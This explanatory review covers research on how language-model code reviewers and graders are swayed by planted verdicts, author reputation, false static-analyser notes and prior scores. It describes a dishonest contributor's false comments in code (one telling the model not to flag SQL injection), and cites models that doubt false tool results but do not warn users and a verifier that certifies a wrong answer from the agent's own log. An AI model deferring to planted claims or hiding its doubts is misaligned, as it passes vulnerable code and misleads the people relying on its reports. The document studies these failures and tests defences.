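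The choice of test functions partly explains that close match. The two functions in a PrimeVul pair differ only by the fix, and most of the models could barely tell them apart even without a label. With the neutral prompt, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 91.26% of the vulnerable functions and 90.80% of the repaired ones. If a model always gives both functions in a pair the same verdict, the two gaps must be equal, regardless of the sentence in the prompt. The experiment shows that the labels didn't help these models tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones, but it is weaker evidence of how a label would affect a reviewer who could already do this well.

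### Explicit and implicit verdicts

Six of the eight models moved towards the earlier verdict with both wordings. The table shows the gaps for C and C++, in percentage points. A negative number means the model flagged more functions after the reassuring verdict than after the alarming one.

| Model | Recall gap, explicit | False-positive gap, explicit | Recall gap, implicit | False-positive gap, implicit |
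|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 40.92 | 44.60 | 20.44 | 18.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.05 | 32.42 | 10.08 | 12.92 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 27.70 | 24.37 | 9.66 | 8.51 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 25.39 | 20.31 | 16.61 | 21.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.24 | 9.28 | 9.69 | 8.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.25 | 5.33 | 7.84 | 16.07 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.28 | −10.86 | −0.45 | −1.38 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.44 | −13.51 | 21.61 | 22.28 |

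GPT 5.2's reversal came almost entirely from the VULNERABLE label. Its recall was 90.09% with no verdict and 90.34% with SAFE, but 81.06% with VULNERABLE. The implicit verdicts barely changed its recall.

Mistral reversed with only one wording, flagging fewer vulnerable functions when an analysis had supposedly marked them VULNERABLE but more when they had supposedly failed the pre-merge checks. The same pattern appeared in Java and Python, so it is unlikely to be chance. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that GPT discounts blunt warnings, but they have no tested explanation for either reversal. To learn how earlier verdicts affect its reviewer, a team would have to test its own model with its own wording.

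The researchers also conclude that wording a verdict implicitly weakens the effect of a reassuring verdict but not of an alarming one. On average across five of the six models that followed the label, the reassuring verdict shifted recall from the neutral level by 11.1 points when explicit and 4.1 when implicit. The alarming verdict shifted it by 8.0 points in both cases.

That second average combines large changes that cancel out. The effect of the alarming verdict fell from 16.1 to 7.8 points for Claude and rose from 13.1 to 20.0 for DeepSeek. Llama 3.3, which is not in the average, shows the opposite pattern. Reassurance lowered its recall by about 24 points with either wording, while the alarming verdict raised its recall by 17 points when explicit and lowered it by 3 when implicit. The two wordings also cite different sources, one an automated analysis and the other a set of pre-merge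 checks, so they differ in more than bluntness. The experiment therefore gives little support for a general rule about explicit and implicit verdicts.

### Which defects were most affected

Some defects have a recognisable pattern, such as copying data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the length. Others require a reviewer to follow values through the function. Two of the researchers sorted the 14 most common defect types in PrimeVul into these two groups and compared the average size of the recall gap in each, ignoring its direction.

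Earlier verdicts shifted recall by an average of 16.8 points for the eight vulnerability types that need reasoning and 10.5 points for the six with a recognisable pattern. The shift was largest, at 20.8 points, for reachable assertions, where an attacker's input can trip an internal check and crash the program. Information exposure and integer overflow (a number too large for the space that stores it) came next. The shift was smallest, at 8.8 points, for memory that a program never releases.

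Shahriar and colleagues think that a model is less certain about defects that need reasoning, so a small push can change its verdict. Detection rates support this: averaged across four models, recall with the neutral prompt was about 79% for the types that need reasoning and 91% for the others. The difference between the two groups is more reliable than the exact ranking of types, because a type could be included with as few as nine functions.

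### Is it reasonable to use the verdict?

The models had no way to detect that the researchers had invented the verdicts, but Shahriar and colleagues argue that a model making sensible use of a real verdict would behave differently. If an alarming verdict only prompted a closer look, the model would find nothing wrong with the repaired functions, and false alarms wouldn't rise. A SAFE verdict also leaves the code unchanged, yet it made several models miss vulnerabilities that they had caught without it.

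This rules out closer reading as the main effect, but a reviewer could also sensibly treat the verdict as evidence. Suppose she has read a function and still thinks it equally likely to be vulnerable or sound, and she knows that the scanner marks 70% of vulnerable functions and 30% of sound ones as VULNERABLE. That mark should raise her estimate that the function is vulnerable from 50% to 70%. A reviewer who reasoned like this would flag more functions of both kinds, as the models did.

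The models' explanations are harder to defend. The researchers looked at nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 had cleared with the neutral prompt but flagged when the supposed author was a principal security engineer. GPT identified the real defect in two cases, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. One function could crash if a file contained duplicate names, but GPT instead reported a possible dangling pointer (a reference to memory that the program has stopped using), and there wasn't one. A reviewer who flags code because of outside information, without finding the defect herself, should say so.

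But the prompt left the models little room to admit anything. It required a yes or no, a line number and an explanation of at most ten words, with no text before the answer. Because the yes or no came first, a model that doesn't reason privately before answering had to choose one before writing anything about the code. Shahriar and colleagues didn't test whether the labels would have less influence if the models could write out an analysis first.

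The models also saw each function alone. A missing length check may be harmless if every caller checks the length, and a reviewer who can't see the callers has more reason to rely on someone who might have seen them. Liu and Gao used notes about particular lines, which avoids much of this difficulty.

### Who wrote the code, and how the task is worded

The same study varied the supposed author, who was either a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, or a newly hired junior developer. The five open models (the two Llamas, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral) flagged 13 to 24 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when the engineer was the author than when the junior developer was. About three-quarters of Mistral's gap came from flagging fewer functions for the engineer than for an unnamed author, and the rest came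 from flagging more for the junior developer.

Reputations unrelated to security also had an effect. When the pair was a long-time contributor known for efficient code and a newcomer with a rejected contribution, the open models' average gap grew from 18 to 24 points. The gaps for Claude, GPT and Gemini were under 5 points with either pair of authors.

People make a similar mistake, according to *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with the author randomly labelled as either a Level 1 or a Principal engineer. They rated the code lower for quality, readability and security when it carried the Level 1 label. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations on the combined rating, and the label didn't change how many comments the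 engineers left. The study compared ratings, not the number of defects found, so its effect size can't be compared with the models' recall gaps.

Task wording affected the models more, and more consistently, than author reputation or earlier verdicts. The models were told in one prompt that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly, and in another that missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach. Every model flagged more code as vulnerable after the breach warning, and recall in C and C++ was higher by between 14 points (Claude) and 36 points (Llama 4). The gap was 21 points even for GPT 5.2, which barely responded to implicit verdicts. Nearly all of the average gap came from the sentence about safe code, which lowered recall by about 25 points compared with the neutral prompt.

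Neither sentence claims anything about the code, so this isn't deference. A reviewer who hears that false alarms are expensive may reasonably raise fewer of them. For a sense of scale, Shahriar and colleagues divided each recall gap by the model's neutral recall and averaged the results across languages. The averages were 33.2% for task wording, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for author reputation.

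### Comments that failed to hide vulnerabilities

Using a simulated review system, Shahriar and colleagues also showed that a dishonest contributor could exploit these effects to get vulnerable code past many of the models. An earlier study of dishonest contributors, Thornton's *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026), had more reassuring results. Thornton wrote 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, and compared how often eight models found the vulnerability with and without false comments in the code, such as one saying that a security team had audited and approved it.

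The false comments made no statistically significant difference to any model's detection rate. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93.0% to 91.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 91.9%. Perplexity's Sonar Pro fell the most, by about 4 points, and one small open model did 5 points better with the comments.

The two studies' results for GPT and Gemini differ little. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, the word SAFE changed GPT's recall by less than a point and Gemini's by about 3 points. Claude's 28-point gap does not necessarily contradict Thornton's results, because more than half of it came from the word VULNERABLE and Thornton tested only reassuring claims. SAFE alone still lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall by 12 points, but Thornton used a different Claude model.

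The clearest conflict is over Llama 3.3, because both studies tested it. SAFE lowered its recall by 24 points in one study, while false comments lowered its detection rate by 1 point in the other. Thornton's estimate for Llama has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so a small sample can't explain a difference that large.

The test programs may explain some of the difference. Thornton's were 15 to 60 lines long, and he confirmed that conventional static analysers could detect every vulnerability. Llama found 72% of them when the code had no comments, compared with 52% in PrimeVul. That fits the finding that labels have less influence on defects with a recognisable pattern. The position of the claim may also matter. Thornton put it in the code under review, where a model may treat it as something else to examine, while Shahriar and colleagues put it in the request, where it reads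 like information from the user. Thornton also asked the models to identify vulnerabilities rather than just answer yes or no.

Thornton's scoring could also have hidden an effect of the comments. A script counted a vulnerability as found if the answer contained any of a list of keywords. One comment includes an instruction not to flag the code as SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker alter a database query, so a model could get credit for repeating the phrase while dismissing the problem. Thornton argues that any scoring errors cancel out because he used the same keywords for both versions of the code, but only the commented version contains those words. He checked 14 answers to more elaborate comments and found one that repeated a keyword in this way, but he doesn't report how often this happened with the comments in the main comparison. The SQL injection comment is also partly an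 instruction, so the test mixes false labels with hidden instructions.

All of Thornton's programs were vulnerable, so he couldn't measure false alarms. A model that reported several problems in every program would do well on his test, with or without comments.

Thornton and Shahriar's team also interpret similar patterns differently. When false comments were added to the code, Llama missed 12 vulnerabilities it had found without them and found 11 it had missed. Thornton takes this as a sign that the comments had no effect. Claude's verdicts also changed in both directions when the code author's reputation changed, but Shahriar's team inferred two real effects that cancelled out. Either reading could be right, because neither study shows how many verdicts would have changed if the prompt had stayed the same. Thornton ran each prompt once, and Shahriar's team repeated some of theirs but reported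 only how much the averages varied.

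## True and false notes from a static analyser

A static analyser can give a reviewer something more specific than the label SAFE. It might report that line 11 limits a number before line 13 uses it, which anyone with the code can check. In October 2026, Liu and Gao tested whether language models check such notes against the code. They ran 16,572 security audits, keeping each function the same and changing only the analyser's notes or how the prompt presented them. They used 11 model configurations, each a model with a particular setting, such as reasoning on or off.

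Like Shahriar and colleagues, Liu and Gao took vulnerable functions and their repaired versions from PrimeVul, using 916 pairs in four separate sets. The main set has 187 pairs from 60 projects, including TensorFlow and the Linux kernel, and none of its functions is longer than 150 lines. They chose defects that can leave signs within a single function, such as writing past the end of an array.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced PrimeVul, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed to distinguish the two versions of a function in most pairs and did no better than guessing.

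### A note and its false version

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser. It lists the operations that could go wrong in a function, such as array accesses, divisions and memory releases, and provides at most two kinds of information about each. A "holds here" line states a condition that is true whenever the program reaches the operation. A "concern" line names something the function doesn't guarantee, such as a lower limit on an array index.

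One of their examples comes from GPAC, an open-source multimedia project. They don't name the function, but the line numbers match `svc_parse_slice` in Debian's *av_parsers.c*, an older copy of the source code:

```
10  pps_id = bs_get_ue(bs);
11  if (pps_id > 255)
12      return -1;
13  si->pps = &avc->pps[pps_id];
```

Line 10 reads a number from a video file and line 13 uses it as a position in an array. Line 11 rejects numbers above 255 but accepts negative ones. OSV's *CVE-2021-30022* (2021), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the same mistake in a related GPAC function, where a negative `pps_id` crashes the program. According to OSV's *CVE-2021-40568* (2022), an attacker could use a malformed MP4 file to trigger a buffer overflow in `svc_parse_slice` and possibly run their own code.

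A true note about line 13 would look roughly like this:

```
line 13: avc->pps[pps_id]
  holds here: pps_id <= 255 (line 11)
  concern: pps_id is signed and could be negative
```

To make a false assurance, Liu and Gao replaced the concern with an invented guarantee:

```
line 13: avc->pps[pps_id]
  holds here: pps_id <= 255 (line 11)
  holds here: pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)
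```

In the repaired function, line 11 rejects negative numbers as well. To create a false alarm there, the researchers deleted the true statement about the lower limit and restored the concern that `pps_id` could be negative. If the repair hadn't removed a suitable concern, they picked a real check and wrote that it didn't protect the operation.

The main set had six conditions:

| Notes given to the model | Functions |
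|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| Every true note | 374 |
| True notes about operations affected by the repair | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurances | 83 vulnerable |
| False alarms | 97 repaired |

The prompt's instructions were to reason step by step, cite line numbers and finish with VULNERABLE or SAFE. The models could therefore examine the code before giving a verdict, whereas in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment the verdict came first.

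The prompt also described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, but not for its callers or the functions it calls. A model that accepted a false note was therefore relying on a tool it had been told was reliable. The description may also have made models more likely to accept assurances than concerns, because it gave them a reason to dismiss a concern (a caller might make the missing check) but no reason to doubt an assurance.

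### Measuring the asymmetry

Liu and Gao calculate the shift towards the false claim separately for assurances and alarms, then subtract one from the other:

asymmetry = shift from false assurances − shift from false alarms

In the earlier example, false assurances raised the number of vulnerable functions called safe from 30 to 42 out of 100, a shift of 0.12. Suppose the same model flags 33 of 100 repaired functions when the notes are true and 28 when they contain false alarms. This shift is −0.05, with a minus sign because the verdicts moved away from the claim. The asymmetry is 0.12 − (−0.05) = 0.17.

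A positive asymmetry means that false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did. It doesn't show that the assurances did harm, because the asymmetry would be the same if they had no effect and false alarms moved verdicts away from their claim by 0.17.

Measuring accuracy alone would be worse, because a model that mostly answers VULNERABLE will correctly label most vulnerable functions regardless of the notes, so it can seem unaffected by notes that falsely describe those functions as safe.

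### True notes barely helped

Showing a model every true note raised accuracy by only 2 points for each of the two DeepSeek configurations tested. Notes about the operations affected by the repair raised it by 6 and 4 points. None of these gains was statistically significant. Notes about other operations made almost no difference.

The small gain from relevant notes is surprising, because they can nearly state the answer. For the GPAC function, the true note is that the index could be negative, which is the defect. Liu and Gao think relevant notes help mainly by directing the model's attention to the right operation, since it already has the rest of the code.

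Thornton got better results when he gave models the findings of static analysers as hints to verify. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models found 47% of the vulnerabilities they had missed without help. But all his programs were vulnerable, so believing a warning carried little risk of error. In PrimeVul, a model also has to recognise that the repaired version is safe, and many warnings are about operations unrelated to the vulnerability.

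### False assurances misled several models

The table shows how the first four configurations did with true and false notes about the same operations. "Found" is the share of vulnerable functions flagged, and "cleared" is the share of repaired functions called safe.

| Model | Found, true notes | Found, false assurances | Cleared, true notes | Cleared, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
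| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

Deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions when given false assurances that it had found when given true notes. The reverse happened with one function. Detection dropped similarly for deepseek-v4-pro, but Liu and Gao tested it on only 29 of these functions, too few to rule out chance. The results for the other two configurations barely changed.

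False alarms didn't lower accuracy for any of the four models, and two of the models cleared significantly more repaired functions. Liu and Gao explain that a false alarm leads the model to the flagged operation, where it finds the supposedly missing check. A true note that simply listed the check didn't help as much.

The shift averaged +0.03 for false assurances and −0.10 for false alarms across the four configurations, an asymmetry of +0.13. Most of the asymmetry came from false alarms backfiring. Liu and Gao defined the measure after seeing these results, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

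To confirm it, they wrote down a hypothesis, a list of seven new models and a method of analysis before running any of the models. They recorded digital fingerprints of the plan and the analysis script but published the fingerprints only after collecting the data, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote the plan and script. The mean asymmetry for the new models was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven.

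False assurances influenced the new models more than false alarms did, with average shifts of +0.11 and −0.06 respectively. Detection fell by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. The only model without a positive asymmetry, kimi-k2.6, flagged 79% of the functions even with true notes, and neither kind of false note shifted its verdicts.

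On average, both kinds of false note made models call more functions safe. A model that did this in response to any mistake in the notes would also have a positive asymmetry, so the averages alone don't show that models trust assurances and check alarms. To find out whether they do, Liu and Gao also examined the text of the answers.

### Do the models look?

Deepseek-chat disputed a note in 80% of its answers when the notes contained false alarms, but in 28% when they contained false assurances. The rates were 49% and 14% for deepseek-flash, and 61% and 24% for kimi-k3. These rates come from the phrase search mentioned earlier, which missed about a quarter of the disputes. Correcting for this gives estimates for the DeepSeek answers of 70–81% for false alarms and 43–50% for false assurances.

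Repaired functions also had more false claims on average, about 4.4 each compared with 3.0 for vulnerable ones. This gave models more to dispute, but it can explain only a small part of the gap. If every claim were equally likely to be disputed, the extra claims would raise deepseek-chat's rate from 28% to about 38%, far below 80%.

Qwen-plus behaved differently on the main set, disputing false assurances in 45% of its answers and false alarms in 36%. Its verdict was right in 35 of the 37 answers where it disputed an assurance. This fits the idea that checking protects a model from false assurances but doesn't prove it, because a model may also find it easier to dispute a note about a defect it would have noticed anyway.

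A model could fail to dispute an assurance because it didn't check, or because it checked and couldn't find the mistake. To tell these apart, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the same claims in a separate prompt whose only task was to check them. For each claim, the model had to quote the deciding line and answer CONFIRMED, REFUTED or UNCLEAR.

| Claims | Number | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
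| False assurances | 251 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| False alarms | 428 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True "holds here" lines | 203 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| True concerns | 488 | 45% | 31% | 24% |

The model refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms and rarely rejected true assurances. It had disputed false assurances much less often during the audits, which suggests that it usually could have caught them there but didn't check them.

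Liu and Gao caution that their experiment can't fully separate not looking from not being able to tell whether a note is true, because the two kinds of note require different searches. In 57 pairs where both versions had false notes, the model refuted every false claim for 48 repaired functions but only 36 vulnerable ones. Refuting a false alarm about a repaired function means finding a check that exists, while refuting a false assurance about a vulnerable one means establishing that no such check exists, which may be harder. The researchers ran this test on only one model.

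The false assurances may have been unusually easy to refute as well. Each one cites a line, and the checking prompt says a claim is false if, for example, the cited line doesn't contain the claimed check. A model can therefore reject the GPAC note as soon as it sees `return -1;` on line 12, without working out whether some other line rejects negative numbers. If an analyser misunderstood a real check, its mistake would be much less obvious.

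In the last row of the table, Deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true concerns and confirmed only 31%. If it rejects concerns as readily during an audit, it would dismiss false alarms but also ignore many correct warnings, which may help explain why true notes added so little.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests ways of filtering 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. With methods that let a language model decide which warnings to dismiss, every model tested dismissed some of the confirmed bugs. In the paper's own system, the model only gathers the relevant code and a conventional analyser decides. This system dismissed between 49% and 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept all 40 bugs.

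Liu and Gao's explanation is that an assurance ends the search, though they say their study doesn't directly demonstrate this. A trained tendency to agree, or a prompt that makes alarms stand out, could also produce the pattern.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when agents should refuse to act, describes a case that looks similar. An agent had to assess records whose locations couldn't all be true. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, used a verification tool that examined only the times, then reported that the timestamps were "in full alignment". None of the 11 models in the study questioned the locations. But the researchers also think the models lacked the necessary spatial reasoning, so closer checking might not have helped.

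Models sometimes notice a problem with false information and pass it on anyway. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), researchers altered the results that 14 models received from a web search, a second model and a program that runs code. On average, the models adopted the false results more than a third of the time for each tool and 68% of the time for web search. In their reasoning, the models sometimes questioned the result or even gave the right answer, but they rarely warned the user. Getting a model to check a result may therefore not be enough if it leaves its doubts out of the final answer.

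### Eight ways to present the notes

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes to reduce the harm from false assurances without losing any benefit from true ones. The table shows how many more vulnerable functions, in percentage points, deepseek-chat found than with the ordinary presentation when the notes contained false assurances.

| Name | What changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | An instruction to treat notes as unverified and quote the code before relying on one | 11 |
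| Alarms | No "holds here" lines, only operations and concerns | None |
| Reframe | "To verify: the tool reports" in place of "holds here" | 18, then 8 on new functions |
| Provenance | The text of each cited line printed next to the note | None |
| Verify | A separate call checked the claims, and the audit left out refuted ones | 6 |
| Verify-show | The same separate check, but the audit listed refuted claims as contradicted by the code | 13, then 12 on new functions |
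| Commit | A first verdict without notes, then a second look with them | 5 |
| Commit-verify | Commit, using the notes from verify-show | 6 |

They tried the first four on the main set. Provenance had no effect, even though it made the contradiction visible by showing `return -1;` in the prompt right beside the claim that line 12 rejects negative numbers.

Reframing worked best of these four, raising detection from 64% to 82%, with 16 functions gained and one lost. If reframing had no effect, a result this strong would arise by chance about one time in a thousand, even after correcting for testing several presentations.

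The improvement didn't hold up on 66 vulnerable functions from a new set. Detection rose only from 38% to 45%, with ten detections gained and five lost, which could easily be chance. Liu and Gao conclude that they had overestimated the benefit because they picked the best of four presentations on the same functions they used to measure it. The best result in a small test is often partly due to chance, so it tends to shrink on new data.

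The second test also used different functions, which could be up to 300 lines long and have any type of defect. False assurances did less measurable harm on these functions, so reframing had less to recover. The second test therefore doesn't show that reframing is useless. A gain of 8 points would be worth having, but 66 functions are too few to tell whether it is real.

After this failure, the researchers changed their method. They compared the remaining four presentations on a development set of 237 pairs, chose the best, and tested it once on 300 pairs they hadn't used before. The best was verify-show, which raised detection on the development set from 59% to 72%.

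In verify-show, the separate call checks the claims as in the refutation test above. The audit then receives the confirmed notes, the unclear notes, marked as such, and a list of claims that the code contradicts. For the GPAC function, that list would include the claim that line 12 rejects negative numbers.

On the final test, verify-show raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%. The model detected 23 functions it had missed before and missed six it had detected. Its accuracy with true notes didn't change. It disputed a note in 114 of its 141 answers, up from 56.

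The results for qwen-plus were weaker. Its detection rose from 78% to 84%, which wasn't statistically significant, and it didn't dispute the notes any more often. With true notes, the share of vulnerable functions it found fell by about 5 percentage points after the checking step. That drop could also be chance, but the check may reduce detection for some models when the notes are true. The check also doubles the number of calls.

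Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, also got better results with a separate check. They introduced faults into four agents' tools, then added a monitor that checked the tools' output and sent the agent instructions on what to correct. The share of runs in which the agent recovered and answered correctly rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share ending in a confident false answer fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The faults came from failing tools rather than a mistaken analysis of code, so the study supports the general approach more than this particular version.

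### What verify-show may be correcting

In the "alarms" presentation, Liu and Gao removed all the assurances, including the false ones, and detection didn't improve. This suggests that the false assurances weren't the only thing misleading the model.

A false assurance adds a wrong guarantee to the notes and removes the true concern it replaces, so some of the drop in detection may come from losing a correct hint. Deleting the guarantee leaves a list of operations with no warning on the dangerous one, which the model may take as a sign that the operation is safe. Testing the same functions with no notes would help separate the effect of the wrong guarantee from the effect of the missing concern.

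This would also explain why verify-show worked better than deleting the refuted claims. Listing "pps_id >= 0" as contradicted by the code shows the model that nothing rejects negative numbers, which the missing concern would also have shown. On the final test, deepseek-chat found about 60% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, 54% with false assurances, and 66% when verify-show was added to the false assurances. Because 66% is higher than the result with true notes, verify-show must have done more than undo the harm from the false notes, probably by also directing the model to the defect.

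That is still useful in practice, since a refuted guarantee can lead a reviewer straight to a missing check. But the 12-point gain shouldn't be read as a 12-point drop in deference.

The "commit" presentation did little against false assurances, but it was the only one that made true notes measurably useful. It added 5 points of accuracy on the development set when the model received every true note. Liu and Gao compare it to techniques that make people form their own judgment before seeing a computer's advice. But the second prompt also warned the model that the tool was sometimes wrong and told it to keep its first verdict unless it found a concrete reason to change it, so any of these changes could have produced the gain. The researchers didn't repeat the test on the final set.

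When the notes were true, however, removing the "holds here" assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate for vulnerable functions by 10 points. A correct assurance can help a model find a defect by showing which checks exist and, by omission, which don't.

### Other models and real tools

The size of the effect varied between samples, even for the same model. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected by false assurances on the main set, but its detection rate on the final test set fell from 89% with true notes to 78% with false assurances. For deepseek-chat, the drop was 11 points on the main set and 6 on the final one, and the smaller drop wasn't statistically significant. When Liu and Gao pooled the sets, detection fell by 8 points for both models. They hadn't planned this analysis, but it uses 290 functions for deepseek-chat and 224 for qwen-plus, so 8 points is probably a better estimate of the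 effect on these two models than the largest drops.

All 11 configurations used models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google might respond differently, as GPT 5.2 did to bare verdicts. Only two configurations used reasoning, both at a low setting, because at the default setting the models often ran out of space before giving a verdict. So the experiment can't show whether a model that reasons for longer would check more assurances.

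The models also saw one C or C++ function at a time and couldn't run it or open other files. An agent with the whole project might catch more false notes, or it might have so many notes to read that it checks fewer of them.

Real analysers make mistakes too, though not necessarily like these. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two widely used analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human judgments of 1,080 code samples written by language models. Semgrep's reports were right for 65% of the samples and CodeQL's for 61%. CodeQL classified 80% of the samples as secure, but only 61% were, so it wrongly passed at least 19% of all samples. A wrong pass is a false assurance about a whole program, whereas Liu and Gao tested invented guarantees about single operations.

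The two researchers suggest that real mistakes could mislead models more than theirs did, because real mistakes may be harder to refute. That is plausible, but a model would also be more reasonable to accept a mistake it couldn't detect from the code. The study is a preprint, and the researchers have published their code and the models' answers. Others could therefore repeat the audits with notes from a production analyser, though they would first have to check by hand which notes were true.

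## Earlier scores and claimed results given to a model that checks answers

Language models also grade work outside security review, such as summaries, customer messages and solutions to maths problems. The prompt may include the grade from an earlier round, a log of how somebody reached the answer, or a statement that the user presents as true. Any of these can mislead the model, much as earlier verdicts on code did.

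### Earlier scores in grading

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, an August 2026 study from the messaging company Infobip, compared three prompts for grading the same text:

- the text and the grading criteria, with no history
- the same, plus a note that the text was a revision
- the same, plus the revision note, an attempt number and a prior score

Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The researchers drew the prior scores at random from below the pass mark, so the scores contained no information about the texts. The models gave lower grades on average when shown the full history of prior scores than when shown none, and for seven of them the drop was larger than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average grade fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average grade fell by 0.41 points. The average drop was 0.05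 points for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

Anchoring is the pull of a value seen first on a later judgement. Anchoring alone should make a prior score of 1.0 lower the grade more than a prior score of 3.9. GPT-4.1 behaved this way on one summary, where each extra point in the prior score raised its grade by about 0.27. But on a piece of creative writing, it gave a 5 with no history and a grade in the 4s with every prior score tried, from 1.0 to 3.9. There it may have reacted to being told that the text had failed before, regardless of the score.

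### Wrong labels on real messages

The researchers also used 441 cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled all 441 cases with and without an earlier label in the prompt. The earlier label was always wrong, being the classifier's answer for the 222 cases it had misclassified and one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, for the other 219.

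| | No history | Wrong label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors: GPT-4.1 corrected them | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Classifier's errors: GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| Classifier's correct cases: GPT-4.1 was also correct | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Classifier's correct cases: GPT-4.1 gave the planted label | 11.4% | 18.7% |

GPT-4.1 corrected 25 of the classifier's errors when it was shown the wrong label, compared with 48 when it was not. In the other group, it switched to the planted label on 17 of the 167 cases it had got right without one.

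GPT-4.1 made about two-thirds of the classifier's mistakes without seeing them, perhaps because both models found the same messages confusing. A repeated mistake therefore doesn't prove deference, and only the increase of about 16 points when GPT-4.1 saw them can be evidence of it.

The researchers don't attribute even that increase entirely to the label, because the prompt with the label also contained an attempt number and had a different layout. The revision note doesn't explain the increase, because GPT-4.1 corrected 23.0% of the errors when it saw that note alone. To isolate the label's effect, they would need a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant value in place of the label.

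The 219 correct cases suggest that the label itself mattered. Each had two possible wrong answers, and a confusing layout should have made both more common. GPT-4.1 gave the planted wrong answer 7.3 percentage points more often. Assuming all its answers were valid labels, it gave the other wrong answer only about half a point more often (12.8% instead of 12.3%).

Every earlier label shown to GPT-4.1 in this test was wrong. In real use, about half of the classifier's labels would be right, and following those would prevent some mistakes. The test therefore measured the harm from wrong labels, but not whether showing the classifier's labels does more harm than good.

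### Warnings and step-by-step grading

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt: a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, and a step-by-step instruction to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before deciding.

On the 219 correct cases, the planted label lowered accuracy by 7.8 points with the ordinary prompt, 5.5 with step-by-step grading and 0 with the warning. The last figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Even without any history, step-by-step grading lowered accuracy from 76% to 68%.

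The wrong label still reduced corrections of the classifier's errors, from 36.9% to 22.5% with step-by-step grading and from 29.7% to 22.5% with the warning. Both additions raised the number of corrections, however, so they were useful on these cases.

For numerical grades, the researchers tested the warning and step-by-step grading on a single summary. The history lowered GPT-4.1's grade by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step grading. With the warning, the grade still fell, but the size of the prior score no longer made a difference. It seems a model can give a text a lower grade because it has a history, even when the prior score's value has no effect.

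### A log accepted as proof

A log of somebody's work looks like better evidence than a score alone, because it includes the steps. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such logs, together with the finished files, to check an AI agent's work. Six model roles break the work into claims, decide what to check, run the checks and review the evidence. An ordinary program then calculates the verdict. The role that writes the final requirements receives only the task and basic information about the starting files, so the agent can't lower the standard by describing its work favourably.

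This precaution wasn't enough on a document-ranking task. The agent had to rank the documents in a file by their similarity to a query and save the fifth. A model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists *a* and *b* was the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

In one run, the agent got the ranking wrong and saved the wrong document. Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, for all six roles, and the check went as follows:

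1. Luna required that the saved document really be the fifth most similar.
2. To test this, it consulted the agent's own log, which contained the wrong ranking.
3. The saved document agreed with the log, so the system marked the answer VERIFIED, with a score of 0.9998.

The log recorded that the agent had saved the document it ranked fifth, but only a new calculation could show whether the ranking was right. Luna had written a sound requirement without seeing the agent's account, but then used that account as the evidence.

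When GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, filled all the roles, the verdict was PARTIAL. Sun and colleagues count this as the correct outcome because the system no longer certified a wrong answer. But Terra hadn't recalculated the ranking either. It required only that the log list line 14 in fifth place, with a similarity of 0.546, and that the saved file match. The verdict was PARTIAL because part of the log was unavailable, and under the system's rules the wrong answer might have passed if the log had been complete.

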